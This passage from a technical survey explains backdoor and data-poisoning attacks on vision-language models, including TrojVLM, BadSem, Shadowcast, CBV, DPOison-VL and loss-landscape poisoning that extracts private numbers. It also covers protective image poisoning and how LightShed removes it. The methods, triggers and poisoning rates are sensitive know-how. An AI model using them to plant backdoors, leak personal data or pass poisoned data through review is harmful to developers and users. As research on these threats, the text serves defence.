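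In an invented example, a poisoned caption has ten ordinary tokens and one inserted word, "banana". Before the attack, the model gives each ordinary token a probability of 0.5 and "banana" a probability of 1 in 100,000. The ten ordinary tokens together contribute a loss of 6.9, and "banana" contributes 11.5, or 62% of the total. Training therefore begins by making "banana" more likely on poisoned images, while also making it less likely on clean ones. The model can reduce the loss on both kinds of image only by distinguishing them, and the trigger is the only feature that reliably does so.

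In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each term by changing the balance between them. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 so that a small logo in the corner of an image would change its caption. One version of the attack replaces "dog" with "cat", and the other adds a web address. The table shows how often each change appeared in the captions of 100 test images, with and without the logo.

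| Weight of the poisoned term | "Cat" for "dog", with logo | Without logo | Added web address, with logo | Without logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 63% | 1% | 71% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 2% | 89% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

When the weight on the poisoned term is 1, the clean term disappears and every remaining image carries the logo. The model therefore learned to write the attacker's text but not to limit it to images with the logo. Such a model misbehaves on nearly every input, which a developer would notice at once. A backdoor needs both clean and poisoned examples, but an outsider who poisons someone else's dataset doesn't have to supply the clean ones because the dataset already contains them.

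### Inserting a set text into a fluent caption

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) attacks BLIP-2 using a trigger patch of 20 by 20 pixels, less than 0.8% of the image. The poisoned captions are correct ones with a word, a sentence or a web address inserted at a random position. The attack trains only the Q-Former, the connector between the vision encoder and the language model, and keeps the other two frozen.

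The inserted text appeared in 97.6% to 99.7% of captions for images with the patch in three captioning datasets (Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO). These results match those the paper lists for a 10% poisoning rate. At 5%, the success rate on Flickr8k was still 97.3%. Smaller patches were less effective, with success rates of 83% at 10 by 10 pixels and 66% at 5 by 5.

Lyu and colleagues measured fluency separately by deleting the inserted text from each caption and comparing the rest with captions written by people. They used several scores, including CIDEr, which gives more credit for matching informative phrases than common ones. On Flickr30k, an unpoisoned model scored 95.1 on clean images. The backdoored model scored 99.4 on images with the patch when the inserted text was a sentence. Two older attacks had higher success rates, inserting their text every time, but their captions scored lower.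 BadNet, which also uses a patch, scored 75.8, and an attack that blends a second picture into the image scored 7.6.

Lyu and colleagues attribute poor captions to the ordinary loss. In their examples, these captions contained phrases such as "eating a spoon" or repeated the inserted text. They added a second loss that compares each predicted token's vector with that of the correct token. This had a modest effect; removing it lowered the CIDEr score on Flickr8k by 2.3 to 5.9 points, depending on the inserted text.

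Lyu and colleagues also tested where the backdoor was located by keeping the 1% of image vectors that contained the trigger and setting the others to zero. The model still wrote the attacker's sentence, followed by a generic description of a man in a white shirt. With every vector set to zero, it wrote only the generic description. Since the language model was frozen, the connector must have learned to turn the patch into vectors that make the language model write the sentence. A developer who freezes the two large components and trains only the small connector between them is therefore still exposed to the attack.

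### Triggers split between the image and the question

A user may set off a single-trigger backdoor by accident and discover it. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021) reduced this risk by requiring two triggers at once: a patch in the centre of the image and the word "consider" at the start of the question. When both were present, the model answered "wallet". The attacked models were older question-answering models with 23 to 210 million parameters, all of which received their images through a frozen object detector.

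In early attempts, the models learned to respond to the word but not the patch. Walmer and colleagues therefore included poisoned examples that paired just one of the triggers with the correct answer. These made up two thirds of the poisoned examples, so at a poisoning rate of 1%, about 0.33% of the training examples had a false answer.

With plain coloured patches, the attack succeeded at most 80.1% of the time, and the word alone set off the backdoor on almost 30% of questions. Walmer and colleagues then computed patches that produce a strong, consistent response in the detector. With the best of these, success averaged 98.3% over eight models, and the word alone set off the backdoor only 1.1% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack with the computed patch still succeeded 91.1% of the time.

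Backdoors triggered only by a word in the question worked on every attempt, while those triggered only by a plain patch in the image worked 59% of the time on average, with large differences between models. The word reaches the model intact as a token, but the patch may be lost when the image first passes through a detector that was not trained to recognise it.

### Why the same patch works on one model and fails on another

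Current vision-language models use a vision encoder instead of an object detector, but an encoder can also miss the patch. In *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a white 20-by-20-pixel square, always in the bottom-right corner, as a baseline for their own attack. They added 250 poisoned examples to 5,000 clean ones. The square succeeded less than 3% of the time on all four models, while a trigger word in the question succeeded every time. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a patch with the same pixel dimensions succeeded about 98% of the time.

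Zhong and colleagues suggest that the encoder produces almost the same vectors with and without the patch, which leaves the model little to learn from. A test by Yuan and colleagues supports this. Freezing LLaVA's vision encoder cut the success rate of the attack that changed "dog" to "cat" from 98% to 26%, and of the attack that added a web address from 100% to 48%. But Lyu and colleagues also froze the encoder, and their 5-by-5 patch still worked two thirds of the time, so freezing cannot be the whole explanation, and patch size does not explain it either.

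The amount and kind of training may explain more of the gap. Lyu and colleagues retrained BLIP-2's connector, which selects what information from the encoder reaches the language model. Zhong and colleagues made three passes over a small dataset with LoRA, which trains a few added parameters instead of the original ones. When they put the white square in random places, it succeeded 87% to 90% of the time on Llama 3.2 Vision. On Qwen2-VL (7B), it succeeded about 80% of the time with one dataset and less than 1% with the other. These uneven results resemble the threshold that Carlini and Terzis found for randomly placed patches in contrastive models. A patch's success on one vision-language model therefore does not reliably predict its success on another.

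### Triggers that need no added mark

BadSem, the main attack of Zhong and colleagues, uses a mismatch between the image and the question as its trigger. A question about a red curtain sets off the backdoor if the curtain in the picture is white, but gets a normal answer if the curtain is red. The researchers made the poisoned examples by changing a colour or an object in either the question or the image. They tested the attack on LLaVA-1.5, two sizes of Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision, using the question-answering datasets VQAv2 and GQA.

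With 250 poisoned examples beside 5,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded between 91% and 100% of the time. With 50, about 1% of the data, the version that changes objects in the question still succeeded between 89% and 96% of the time on the two models listed. The trigger is probably the mismatch between image and question rather than traces of image editing, because models trained on edited images also gave the attacker's answer over 98.7% of the time when the image was unedited and the question didn't match it.

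These success rates somewhat overstate how reliably the attack works, because Zhong and colleagues tried several mismatches for each test example and counted a success if *any* of them produced the attacker's answer. If a single mismatch worked half the time and they tried five independent ones, the measured success rate would be 97%. The success rate per mismatch rose with the amount of poison, but the paper reports it less prominently.

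The backdoor also activated on some ordinary questions. In the worst case, LLaVA gave the attacker's answer to 6.8% of VQAv2 questions that described a colour correctly, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 62.2% to 57.8%. For object mismatches, the rate of false activation was almost always below about 1%. A developer who specifically tested questions about colour would have had a reasonable chance of noticing something odd.

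Users can set off this kind of backdoor without the attacker's help. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a shopper who confuses pork with beef. The attacker does not need to place a patch in front of the model later, but cannot choose the victim or when the attack happens.

*Shadow-Activated Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty. In a conversation over several turns, users upload their own photographs and ask whatever they like, so an attacker has few chances to add a mark to the input. In a shadow-activated backdoor, the trigger is instead an ordinary object or topic. The model adds the attacker's content when the conversation concerns that object or topic and behaves normally otherwise. Clean accuracy here covers only the model's answers about everything else, and a benchmark that never shows the chosen object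 would miss the backdoor.

Yuan and colleagues' word-substitution attack works only when an image has an added logo and its caption would normally contain the word to be replaced. If that word is "dog", an image with the logo but no dog gets its usual caption. Across five pairs of words, substitution succeeded 97.4% of the time on captions and 65.2% on question answering. Adding a set phrase succeeded 99.6% of the time on captions and 28.2% on question answering. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower rates on question answering to its shorter answers, which leave less room for a long addition. The backdoor training also used a prompt asking for a detailed description of the image, so the change of task may have contributed.

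How well a trigger works also depends on what the attacker wants the model to write. *Under the Skin* (2026) reports results for four kinds of text trigger on Llama 3.2 (11B). One made the model refuse a request every time but produced negative sentiment, another chosen behaviour, only 19% of the time. A second trigger produced both behaviours every time, and a third produced neither.

A careful reviewer who compared each image with its answer could spot many of the poisoned examples in these attacks, unlike clean-label poison.

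### What the attacker has to control

Four of these attacks have results on VQAv2. The table shows one configuration of each. The papers use different scores for clean performance, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Attack and model | Poisoned share of training examples | Attack success rate | Clean performance, before and after | Who runs the training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, BLIP-2 | 10% | 99.5% to 99.7% | 66.1, then 65.5 to 66.7 | Attacker |
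| Walmer and colleagues, small model with the best computed patch | 1% | 98.3% | Almost unchanged | Attacker |
| Yuan and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5, word substitution | Each image appears with and without the trigger | 65.2% | 61.7, then 60.8 | Attacker |
| Zhong and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5, wrong object in the question | 4.8% | 99.8% | 66.9, then 66.5 | Victim |

Three of the four studies give the attacker much more than write access to the data. Lyu and colleagues assume control of all the data and the training process, Yuan and colleagues describe a malicious developer or service provider, and Walmer and colleagues assume the attacker supplies a finished model. The attacks may not need all of this access, and several of the experiments show what an attacker could still do with poisoned data alone.

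The attack by Lyu and colleagues would probably remain mostly effective without control of the training loss, since success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points when they trained with the ordinary language-modelling loss alone. This test is not conclusive, because their printed formula averages the loss over clean and poisoned examples separately and then adds the two averages. If the code follows the formula, the poisoned 10% of the data counts as much as the clean 90%, so each poisoned example has nine times the weight of a clean one. An attacker outside the training process cannot set this weighting. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, lowering the weight of the poisoned term from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced success by 6 to 11 percentage points, and lowering it to 0.05 reduced success by about 30. The extra weight may therefore matter little at a poisoning rate of 10% and much more at lower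 rates.

The custom loss of Yuan and colleagues does more to preserve caption quality than to make the attack succeed. It includes a term that keeps the image vectors close to those of the original model. Without that term, and with equal weight on the other two, their method amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset in which half the images carry the trigger. The word-substitution attack still succeeded 97% of the time, but a measure of overlap with reference captions fell from 31.6 to 25.0. When the attack added a web address instead, caption quality hardly changed. Even so, few outsiders could supply half of a dataset. In the same paper, a BadNets-style patch attack on LLaVA succeeded 42% of the time at substitution and 56% at adding text.

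Walmer and colleagues trained their models with the default settings, so an outsider with write access could in principle get a similar result by submitting the same examples. The best patches, however, require a copy of the victim's object detector. That was plausible because many developers used the same public detectors, much as they now share vision encoders. (An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a shared encoder directly, before anyone connects it to a language model.)

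In VLOOD, the attacker has no access to the original training data, according to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026). The attacker instead uses other kinds of images and text, from outside that data's distribution. The attacker still has to run the training to apply VLOOD's custom losses and, according to Zhong and colleagues, to adjust the balance between clean and poisoned examples as it runs.

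An attacker who can alter the training data may still not know what images and questions users will submit. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied instruction tuning in which the training and test data come from different domains, and found that backdoors carry over better when the trigger is distinctive and does not depend on a particular kind of data or model architecture. With such a trigger, the attacker no longer needs data that closely matches the victim's, but still has to get poisoned examples into the tuning set. The mismatch trigger fits this finding, since models that Zhong and colleagues poisoned with GQA data gave the attacker's answer almost 99% of the time on VQAv2.

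BadSem is therefore the only attack in the table that was tested under the conditions an outsider would face. In Zhong and colleagues' scenario, a company assembles its training data from several third-party sources, one of them malicious, and the attacker does not know the architecture or the training procedure. Fine-tuning services, which let users customise a model without training one themselves, create a similar opening. *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (Rong, Huang and colleagues) links the growth of these services to concerns about backdoors. If a customer uploads a dataset that someone else has poisoned, the attacker influences the data while the provider keeps control of the loss.

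### Poison that makes a model reveal other people's data

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack meant to make a model reveal information the attacker does not know, such as a patient's Social Security number on a medical form in the victim's training data. In the attacks discussed so far, the attacker instead chooses what the model will write. Loss landscape poisoning does not need a backdoor, since an ordinary question about the form is enough to extract the number.

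The attacker knows the record's format but not the secret. The poisoned examples resemble the real record but contain wrong values. In the data-only version, Al Mamun and colleagues design them so that the victim's normal training makes those wrong values less likely. Training on the real record makes the true value more likely. The true value then has a low loss while similar values have a high loss, and the model memorises the true value instead of learning a general pattern for such numbers.

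Al Mamun and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 (7B) and two sizes of InstructBLIP, with 100 medical forms as targets. They counted a secret as extractable if the model gave it a probability above 10%, so an attacker who asked ten times would have at least a 65% chance of getting it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Before poisoning, 1% to 7% of the secrets were extractable. After poisoning, 91% and 96% were extractable from the two InstructBLIP models and 98% from LLaVA. Raising the threshold to 50% lowered the range to 83–90%. Poisoning did not change accuracy on validation data.

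The attack used 100 poisoned examples for each of 100 secrets. Adding these 10,000 examples to the 200,000 training samples described for this experiment gives a poisoning rate of 4.8%, or 4.3% if the same datasets held 224,000 samples, as the paper says elsewhere. Either rate is high for an outsider to achieve. An attacker who wanted only one person's number might need only 100 examples, about 0.05% of the data, but Al Mamun and colleagues tested a single target only on a small text model, GPT-2 Small, where the probability of the secret rose from 0.003 to 0.44.

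On GPT-2 Small, 100 poisoned examples worked better than 500 or 1,000, and 50 had little effect, so the attacker has to guess a suitable amount before the victim trains. The attacker also needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's, and must know enough about the target record to imitate it and later query the victim's model about it. The victim trained for 20 passes over the data. Repetition helps any model memorise, so a model trained for only one or two passes might leak far less.

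### Robots and audio

The same approach extends to models that control robots. BadVLA, a 2025 attack, targets vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. If the model represents movements as tokens, the loss has the same form, with movements in place of words. Instead of preserving fluent text, the attacker must preserve the robot's ability to complete its ordinary tasks. Success rates need more care here than in captioning because making a robot fail is much easier than making it perform a particular movement. A fair test must subtract the failures of an unpoisoned robot.

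Triggers that need no added mark would be well suited to attacks on robots, which work in places the attacker may never visit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an umbrella left in a kitchen could create a mismatch between the scene and the user's command, or that an attacker could put a filter on the camera to shift its colours. However, they tested question answering, so it is unknown how often either trigger would work on a real robot.

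Research on audio is sparser. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) studies backdoors that a speaker's voice activates. An attacker's own voice is an unusually convenient trigger because the attacker can use it at will without adding any sound to the recording, and other users would be unlikely to discover it by accident. The paper also cites work on text models in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

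## How poisoned examples can look correct to a reviewer

In clean-label poisoning, the text correctly describes what a person sees in the image, so a reviewer cannot catch the example by checking whether the two match. The attacker changes the image by amounts too small for most people to notice, so that the vision encoder turns it into the vectors of a different subject. The language model then learns from those vectors.

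A tiny change to every pixel can greatly change the vector an encoder produces because the effects add up. In an invented example, one number in the vector is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each value lies between 0 and 1, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change any value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range. If every change follows the sign of its weight, the number shifts by about 47 (150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255). Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.12. Real encoders are more complicated, but an attacker who has the encoder's gradients can find changes that reinforce each other in much the same way.

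### Why a correct caption can teach the wrong concept

Suppose an attacker wants a vision-language model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker takes a photograph of Biden, *a*, with a text that correctly describes it, and a photograph of Trump, *b*. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, compute an altered photograph *a′* that solves

minimise ‖f(a′) − f(b)‖₂, with ‖a′ − a‖∞ ≤ ε

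where *f* is the vision encoder. The limit *ε*, which they set to 8/255, keeps the altered photograph looking like Biden. Within that limit, the attacker brings its vectors as close as possible to those of the Trump photograph. This is the feature-matching objective, which Xu and colleagues adapted from earlier attacks on image classifiers.

The victim then trains the model on the altered photograph and its text *y*, which lowers −log P(y | f(a′), x) for the request *x*. Since f(a′) is close to f(b), this also lowers −log P(y | f(b), x), so the model becomes more likely to write about Biden when a user submits a picture of Trump. The attack needs no trigger and works on ordinary photographs that the attacker has never handled.

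This reasoning depends on the two photographs' vectors staying similar while the victim model trains. Xu and colleagues froze the vision encoder in their tests on LLaVA-1.5, so the vectors could not change. A developer who also trained the encoder might make the vectors less similar, and these tests don't show how much of the effect would remain.

### Misidentification and persuasion

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 for one pass over 3,500 detailed image descriptions, to which they added between 5 and 200 poisoned examples. One attack made the model identify images of Trump as Biden, and another made it mistake a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's answer gave the attacker's label and did not mention the correct one.

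With 30 poisoned examples, less than 1% of the data, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With 50, the success rate exceeded 95% for the politicians and 80% for the warning lights. Scores on two general question-answering benchmarks hardly changed. Each poisoned image took an average of 86 seconds to compute on one graphics card, so an attacker could make 50 in a little over an hour. However, Xu and colleagues always used the same 3,500 clean examples. If the attack depends on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of examples, matching the 50-example result in a dataset of 200,000 would take about 2,800 poisoned examples.

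They also tested persuasion attacks, in which the model describes an image misleadingly instead of misidentifying what it shows. In one, the model describes junk food as healthy and nutritious. The poisoned images show healthy meals, with captions that a language model has rewritten to stress the health benefits. These captions can be entirely true of the meals pictured, and become misleading only when the fine-tuned model applies them to junk food. People rated the poisoned model's answers as coherent, although slightly less relevant to the junk-food images than before poisoning.

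The other persuasion attack presents playing video games as good for children's physical health. Its success rate overstates the effect of the poisoning, because LLaVA trained only on clean data already produced this claim for roughly half of the test images. A success rate of 90% would therefore mean a gain of only about 40 percentage points.

The attacker needs a copy of the victim's vision encoder to make these poisons, but doesn't need the connector or the language model. Xu and colleagues call this grey-box access. They also tested the attack without that copy by computing poisoned images with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and then training LLaVA-1.5 on them. The attack was weaker but generally still worked, and adding more poisoned examples raised the success rate in every case except the junk-food attack computed with MiniGPT-v2.

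Ordinary image processing did not reliably stop the attack. It still worked on all four tasks when the victim randomly resized and cropped the training images, and on three of the four when the victim compressed them as JPEGs. The attack worked better in most cases when the attacker accounted for this processing while computing the poisoned images.

### Poison made without the victim's model

*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository and waits for someone to train on it.

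Guo and colleagues do not count Shadowcast as clean-label because its attacker rewrites the text. Under their stricter definition, the attacker can change only the images in an existing dataset. This restriction matters less to an attacker who also writes the captions, since a reviewer would find Shadowcast's texts correct too.

CBV is a backdoor attack whose trigger is a faint pattern, computed once, that weakens the match between images and their captions in CLIP. To make a poisoned example, the attacker takes an ordinary captioned image and redraws its most important region with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The attacker steers this process so that the new image's CLIP vector moves towards that of an image with the trigger. Training then links the trigger's features to the words of the unchanged caption. In the main experiment, the trigger was meant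 to make models describe people as dogs, which presumably requires poisoned images whose captions already mention dogs.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, CBV succeeded 84% to 88% of the time on four models, across captioning and question answering. Five older clean-label attacks, designed for classifying images or video, succeeded 5% to 15% of the time, and attacks with false text succeeded 88% to 95% of the time. On LLaVA-1.5, CBV's success rate fell to 60% when the poisoning rate was 2%. Guo and colleagues say the model loses almost no normal performance, but LLaVA's score for caption quality on clean images fell from 131 to 121.

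The attacker doesn't need the victim's model and can use CLIP instead. This probably works because the victims' encoders resemble CLIP. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *DP²-VL* that many current vision-language models rely on CLIP-like image representations. The results are therefore good evidence that an outsider can attack models with CLIP-like encoders, but weaker evidence about a model with an unusual encoder.

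Most of the attack's success seems to come from the poisoned training examples, even though Guo and colleagues computed the trigger to disrupt CLIP. When a simple patch replaced the computed pattern, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time on captions, compared with 84% for the computed pattern.

### Correctly ranked answers that reverse a preference

Preference tuning gives an attacker another opening. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of ranked answers without the separate scoring model described earlier. Each example has an image, a request, a better answer *y⁺* and a worse answer *y⁻*. Training minimises

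L = −log σ(β · m), with m = log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]

Here *π* is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, and *π₀* is the probability that the starting model gives to the same answer. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* sets the scale. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) poisons this stage with preference pairs that a reviewer would approve. One example shows Biden, asks who he is, and ranks "Biden" above "Trump". The attack alters only the image's pixels, again by at most 8/255. After training, the model identifies Trump as Biden and still usually identifies Biden correctly.

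Training on this pair makes "Biden" a more likely answer for the altered picture, but the update also affects the model's answers to other pictures. Jian and Yang choose the alteration so that this side effect falls on Trump. Let *M* be the average margin by which the model prefers the correct answer on pictures of Trump. One training step of size *η* changes *M* by approximately

−η ∇M · g

where *g* is the gradient of the training loss. The attacker alters the images until the gradient on the poisoned pairs points as nearly as possible in the direction of ∇M. Each step then tends to lower *M*, and once *M* is negative, the model on average prefers "Biden" for pictures of Trump.

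The attacker must compute gradients through the whole model, so this method requires white-box access to all of the model's starting parameters, not just the encoder's. Jian and Yang consider this realistic when a developer fine-tunes a model with public weights and collects preference data from several sources. The attacker contributes preference pairs but cannot modify the developer's existing data.

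Adding about 246 poisoned pairs (2%) to 12,283 clean pairs made Qwen3-VL-2B misidentify Trump 80% of the time and call red traffic lights green 98% of the time. Making it call red cars blue took 5% poisoned pairs and succeeded 67% of the time. Random pixel changes of the same maximum size succeeded at most 2.5% of the time, so noise alone does not explain the effect.

Jian and Yang compared this with two other attacks at the same poisoning rates:

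| Attack on Qwen3-VL-2B | Trump as Biden | Red car as blue | Red light as green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings, altered images | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Reversed rankings, unaltered images | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
| Feature matching | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Hiding the poison barely weakened the attack, since openly reversing the rankings worked about equally well. Feature matching mostly failed. Jian and Yang suggest that this is because preference tuning depends on finer distinctions than classification does, but the middle row makes it more likely that the altered images did not come close enough to their targets in this encoder. If the Biden photograph had *exactly* the vectors of a Trump photograph, preferring "Biden" for it would amount to a reversed ranking, and reversed rankings work.

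With JPEG compression, the model still often misidentified Trump at moderate poisoning rates. The traffic-light attack needed more poisoned examples to work, and the car-colour attack stayed weak even with more.

### What it costs to pass review

Zhong and colleagues' mismatch attack showed that an attacker who writes false answers needs no knowledge of the victim's model. To make the examples look correct, the attacker has to avoid false text, which usually requires knowing exactly how some encoder or model responds to pixels.

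| Attack | What a reviewer finds | Model knowledge needed | Poisoning rate | Success | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Answers that do not fit the image | None | 4.8% | 91% to 100% | A mismatch between image and question |
| Xu and colleagues, misidentification | Correct descriptions | The vision encoder | 1.4% | Over 80% and over 95% | None |
| Guo and colleagues | The original captions | None, with CLIP as a stand-in | 5% | 84% to 88% | A faint pattern |
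| Jian and Yang, Qwen3-VL-2B | Correctly ranked answers | All starting parameters | 2% to 5% | 67% to 98% | None |

The success rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The effect of not knowing the target model is clearer within a single study. Jian and Yang's car-colour poison succeeded 86% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B when it was computed for that model, but only 15% of the time when it was computed for the 2-billion-parameter version. They do not state the poisoning rate for the transfer test, so less poison could explain part of the difference. Across three other models, transferred poison succeeded 12.5% to 20.5% of the time on politicians and cars, but 41% to 59% on traffic lights. With the same pairs and unaltered images, success never exceeded 0.5%.

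CBV is a partial exception to this trade-off. Its attacker does not need the victim's parameters, but uses a relatively high poisoning rate and must later supply the trigger. The other two attacks require knowledge that is public for open encoders and models, so the main difficulty is learning which one the victim will use. A developer reveals this by announcing that a product builds on a particular open model.

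Whether the extra work of making poisoned examples look correct is worthwhile depends on whether anyone will review them. False captions may be enough for unreviewed web data. Xu and colleagues argue that clean-label poison is more practical for instruction tuning because developers select that data more carefully.

None of the three papers gives strong evidence that the poison would pass an attentive human review. Xu and colleagues asked people to rate the model's answers, not to pick out the poisoned images. Guo and colleagues relied on example pictures and similarity scores, and Jian and Yang used another AI model to check whether the altered images kept their meaning. The texts in these attacks are correct by design, but the claim that nobody would notice the image changes has weaker support.

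Guo and colleagues show visible specks in images made with Shadowcast. Their comparison may be unfair, though, because they set the size of the change to 0.1 for the older methods. If they used the same scale as Xu and colleagues, 0.1 is about three times the original limit of 8/255. CBV's images look natural but differ considerably from the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.71 (identical images score 1). A developer with the original dataset could find the altered files by comparing the two copies.

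### People who poison their own pictures

Artists and photographers control the files they post, so they can alter what goes into any dataset that scrapes their work. Some researchers propose that they use this control to protect themselves. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for doing this against text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts.

Nightshade also gives an image misleading features while barely changing its appearance, but it targets models that generate images from text. A poisoned picture of a car still looks like a car and has a caption about a car, but it has the features of a cow. Training teaches the model to produce cow-like features in response to the word "car", so a user who asks for a car gets a cow. Making the poison requires an open text-to-image model, but no access to the model that will be trained on the scraped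 data.

Shan and colleagues argue that these models seem safer than they are because their datasets are so large. They examined LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, and found that over 92% of the nouns in its captions appeared with less than 0.04% of the images each. Even "dog" appeared with only 0.1%. To corrupt one word, an attacker has to outweigh the clean images associated with that word and closely related words, which are a tiny fraction of the dataset.

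That fraction can still be a lot of images, since 0.1% of 600 million is 600,000. Yet Shan and colleagues report that fewer than 100 poisoned images can control what Stable Diffusion's SDXL model generates for a prompt, and that 50 had a high probability of making it generate cows when asked for cars. An attack that only paired pictures with the wrong words took 500 to 1,000 images. Shan and colleagues say the computed poisons need fewer images because clean images vary and their effects on training partly cancel out, while the poisons all push the model in the same direction.

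It may also help attackers that many developers update an existing model by training it further on newly collected images. If an update contained 100,000 images and 0.1% of them were clean pictures of dogs, an attacker could match that number with 100 poisoned pictures. The poisoned pictures would still have to overcome what the model had already learned, but they wouldn't have to compete with all 600,000 dog pictures again.

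The damage spreads to related words. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon" and the name of the fantasy artist Michael Whelan. After 250 separate attacks on different prompts, SDXL could no longer generate meaningful images of anything. Shan and colleagues present the attack as a way to deter companies from ignoring requests not to scrape. Glaze, a related tool, is meant to stop someone who fine-tunes a model on 10 to 20 pictures from copying one artist's style. The tool was designed on the assumption that the artist has protected most of those pictures.

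Miao and colleagues apply a similar idea to private photographs. In their scenario, someone collects a person's photos from social media, adds descriptions that give the person's name, possessions or relationships, and fine-tunes a vision-language model on them. Anyone who later shows the model a new photo of that person can learn those details. Their defence, DP²-VL, alters the photos before their owner posts them, again by at most 8/255 per colour value. The changes move each photo's vectors away from their original position and towards the opposite direction, so fine-tuning links the name to vectors that ordinary photos of the person do not produce.

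When Miao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on unprotected photos, the model identified people in 94% of tests with general prompts. When they protected every photo, this fell to 2%. But with 80% of the photos protected, the model still identified people 51% of the time, and 66% when the prompts asked directly about identity. A person with old, unprotected photos online would therefore benefit much less than someone whose photos were all protected.

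The photo's owner also has to guess which model the other person will use. Miao and colleagues report good protection on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but they computed new alterations for each model. Their results show that the method works on several architectures, but they don't show that one protected photo is safe from all of them.

### Whether the protection lasts

Someone who wants to train on photos protected by DP²-VL can first try to clean them. In Miao and colleagues' tests, strong blurring raised the identification rate for fully protected photos from 2% to 32%, and a diffusion-based cleaning method raised it to 28%. Both rates are far below the 94% for unprotected photos, so DP²-VL kept much of its effect. Miao and colleagues list cleaning and unprotected photos as its two main limitations.

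The evidence against Nightshade is stronger. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained to recognise and remove the changes made by tools like Nightshade. These tools are public, so anyone can run them on ordinary pictures and learn what they add. Foerster's university, Cambridge, reports that LightShed detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed's success suggests that existing tools make changes with a regular structure that a detector can learn. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) concludes that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". According to the LightShed project page, the two tools have been downloaded over 8.8 million times in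 total.

A tool's designers could change the pattern, but this would not protect pictures already online. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) points out that an owner has only one chance to protect an image, and cannot secure it again after someone removes the protection. A scraper can keep a copy and wait for a better cleaning method. This is a serious problem for private photographs, where a single successful fine-tuning run exposes the person. Nightshade could still deter some companies if finding and cleaning the poisoned images cost them more than leaving the artists' work alone.

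## How a backdoor arrives through a reused model component

A developer who checks every image and caption in a training set can still end up with a backdoored model, because a component that someone else trained may already contain the backdoor. Training a vision encoder is expensive, so most developers download one and build on it.

The attacker downloads a clean public encoder, trains it further to add a backdoor, and publishes the result, perhaps as an improved version. A developer downloads that version, connects it to a language model and trains the combination on clean data. Once the product is running, the attacker sends it an image with the trigger.

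To describe this, the notation for poisoning needs one addition. Let *θ₀* be the parameters from which the victim's training starts:

poisoning: θ′ = T(X ∪ P; θ₀)

tampered component: θ′ = T(X; θ₀′)

A tampered component changes the starting point of the victim's training but not the victim's data, so the attacker doesn't need write access to that data. They need control of one training run, which can take place on their own computer, and a developer who decides to download the resulting component.

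How far a backdoor can spread depends on which component contains it. Lyu and colleagues' backdoor in BLIP-2's connector can reach only models that use the same connector. An adapter, such as the parameters LoRA adds, fits only the model it was made for. Even a backdoor planted by instruction tuning in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA does not carry over to the 13-billion version, because it depends on the parameters of the whole model. A backdoored vision encoder, however, can be used in both versions of LLaVA and in other models.

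### An altered vision encoder

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack on encoders trained on large image collections without hand-assigned class labels. The paper counts CLIP among these encoders. The attacker has a clean copy of the encoder and 5,000 ordinary images, but knows nothing about the language model that a developer will later attach.

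The attacker first chooses a target picture *t*. Without changing the encoder, they compute a single faint noise pattern *Δ*, again limited to 8/255 per colour value, which moves the vectors of any image towards those of *t*. This pattern becomes the trigger. The attacker then fine-tunes the encoder to meet two conditions for every image *x*:

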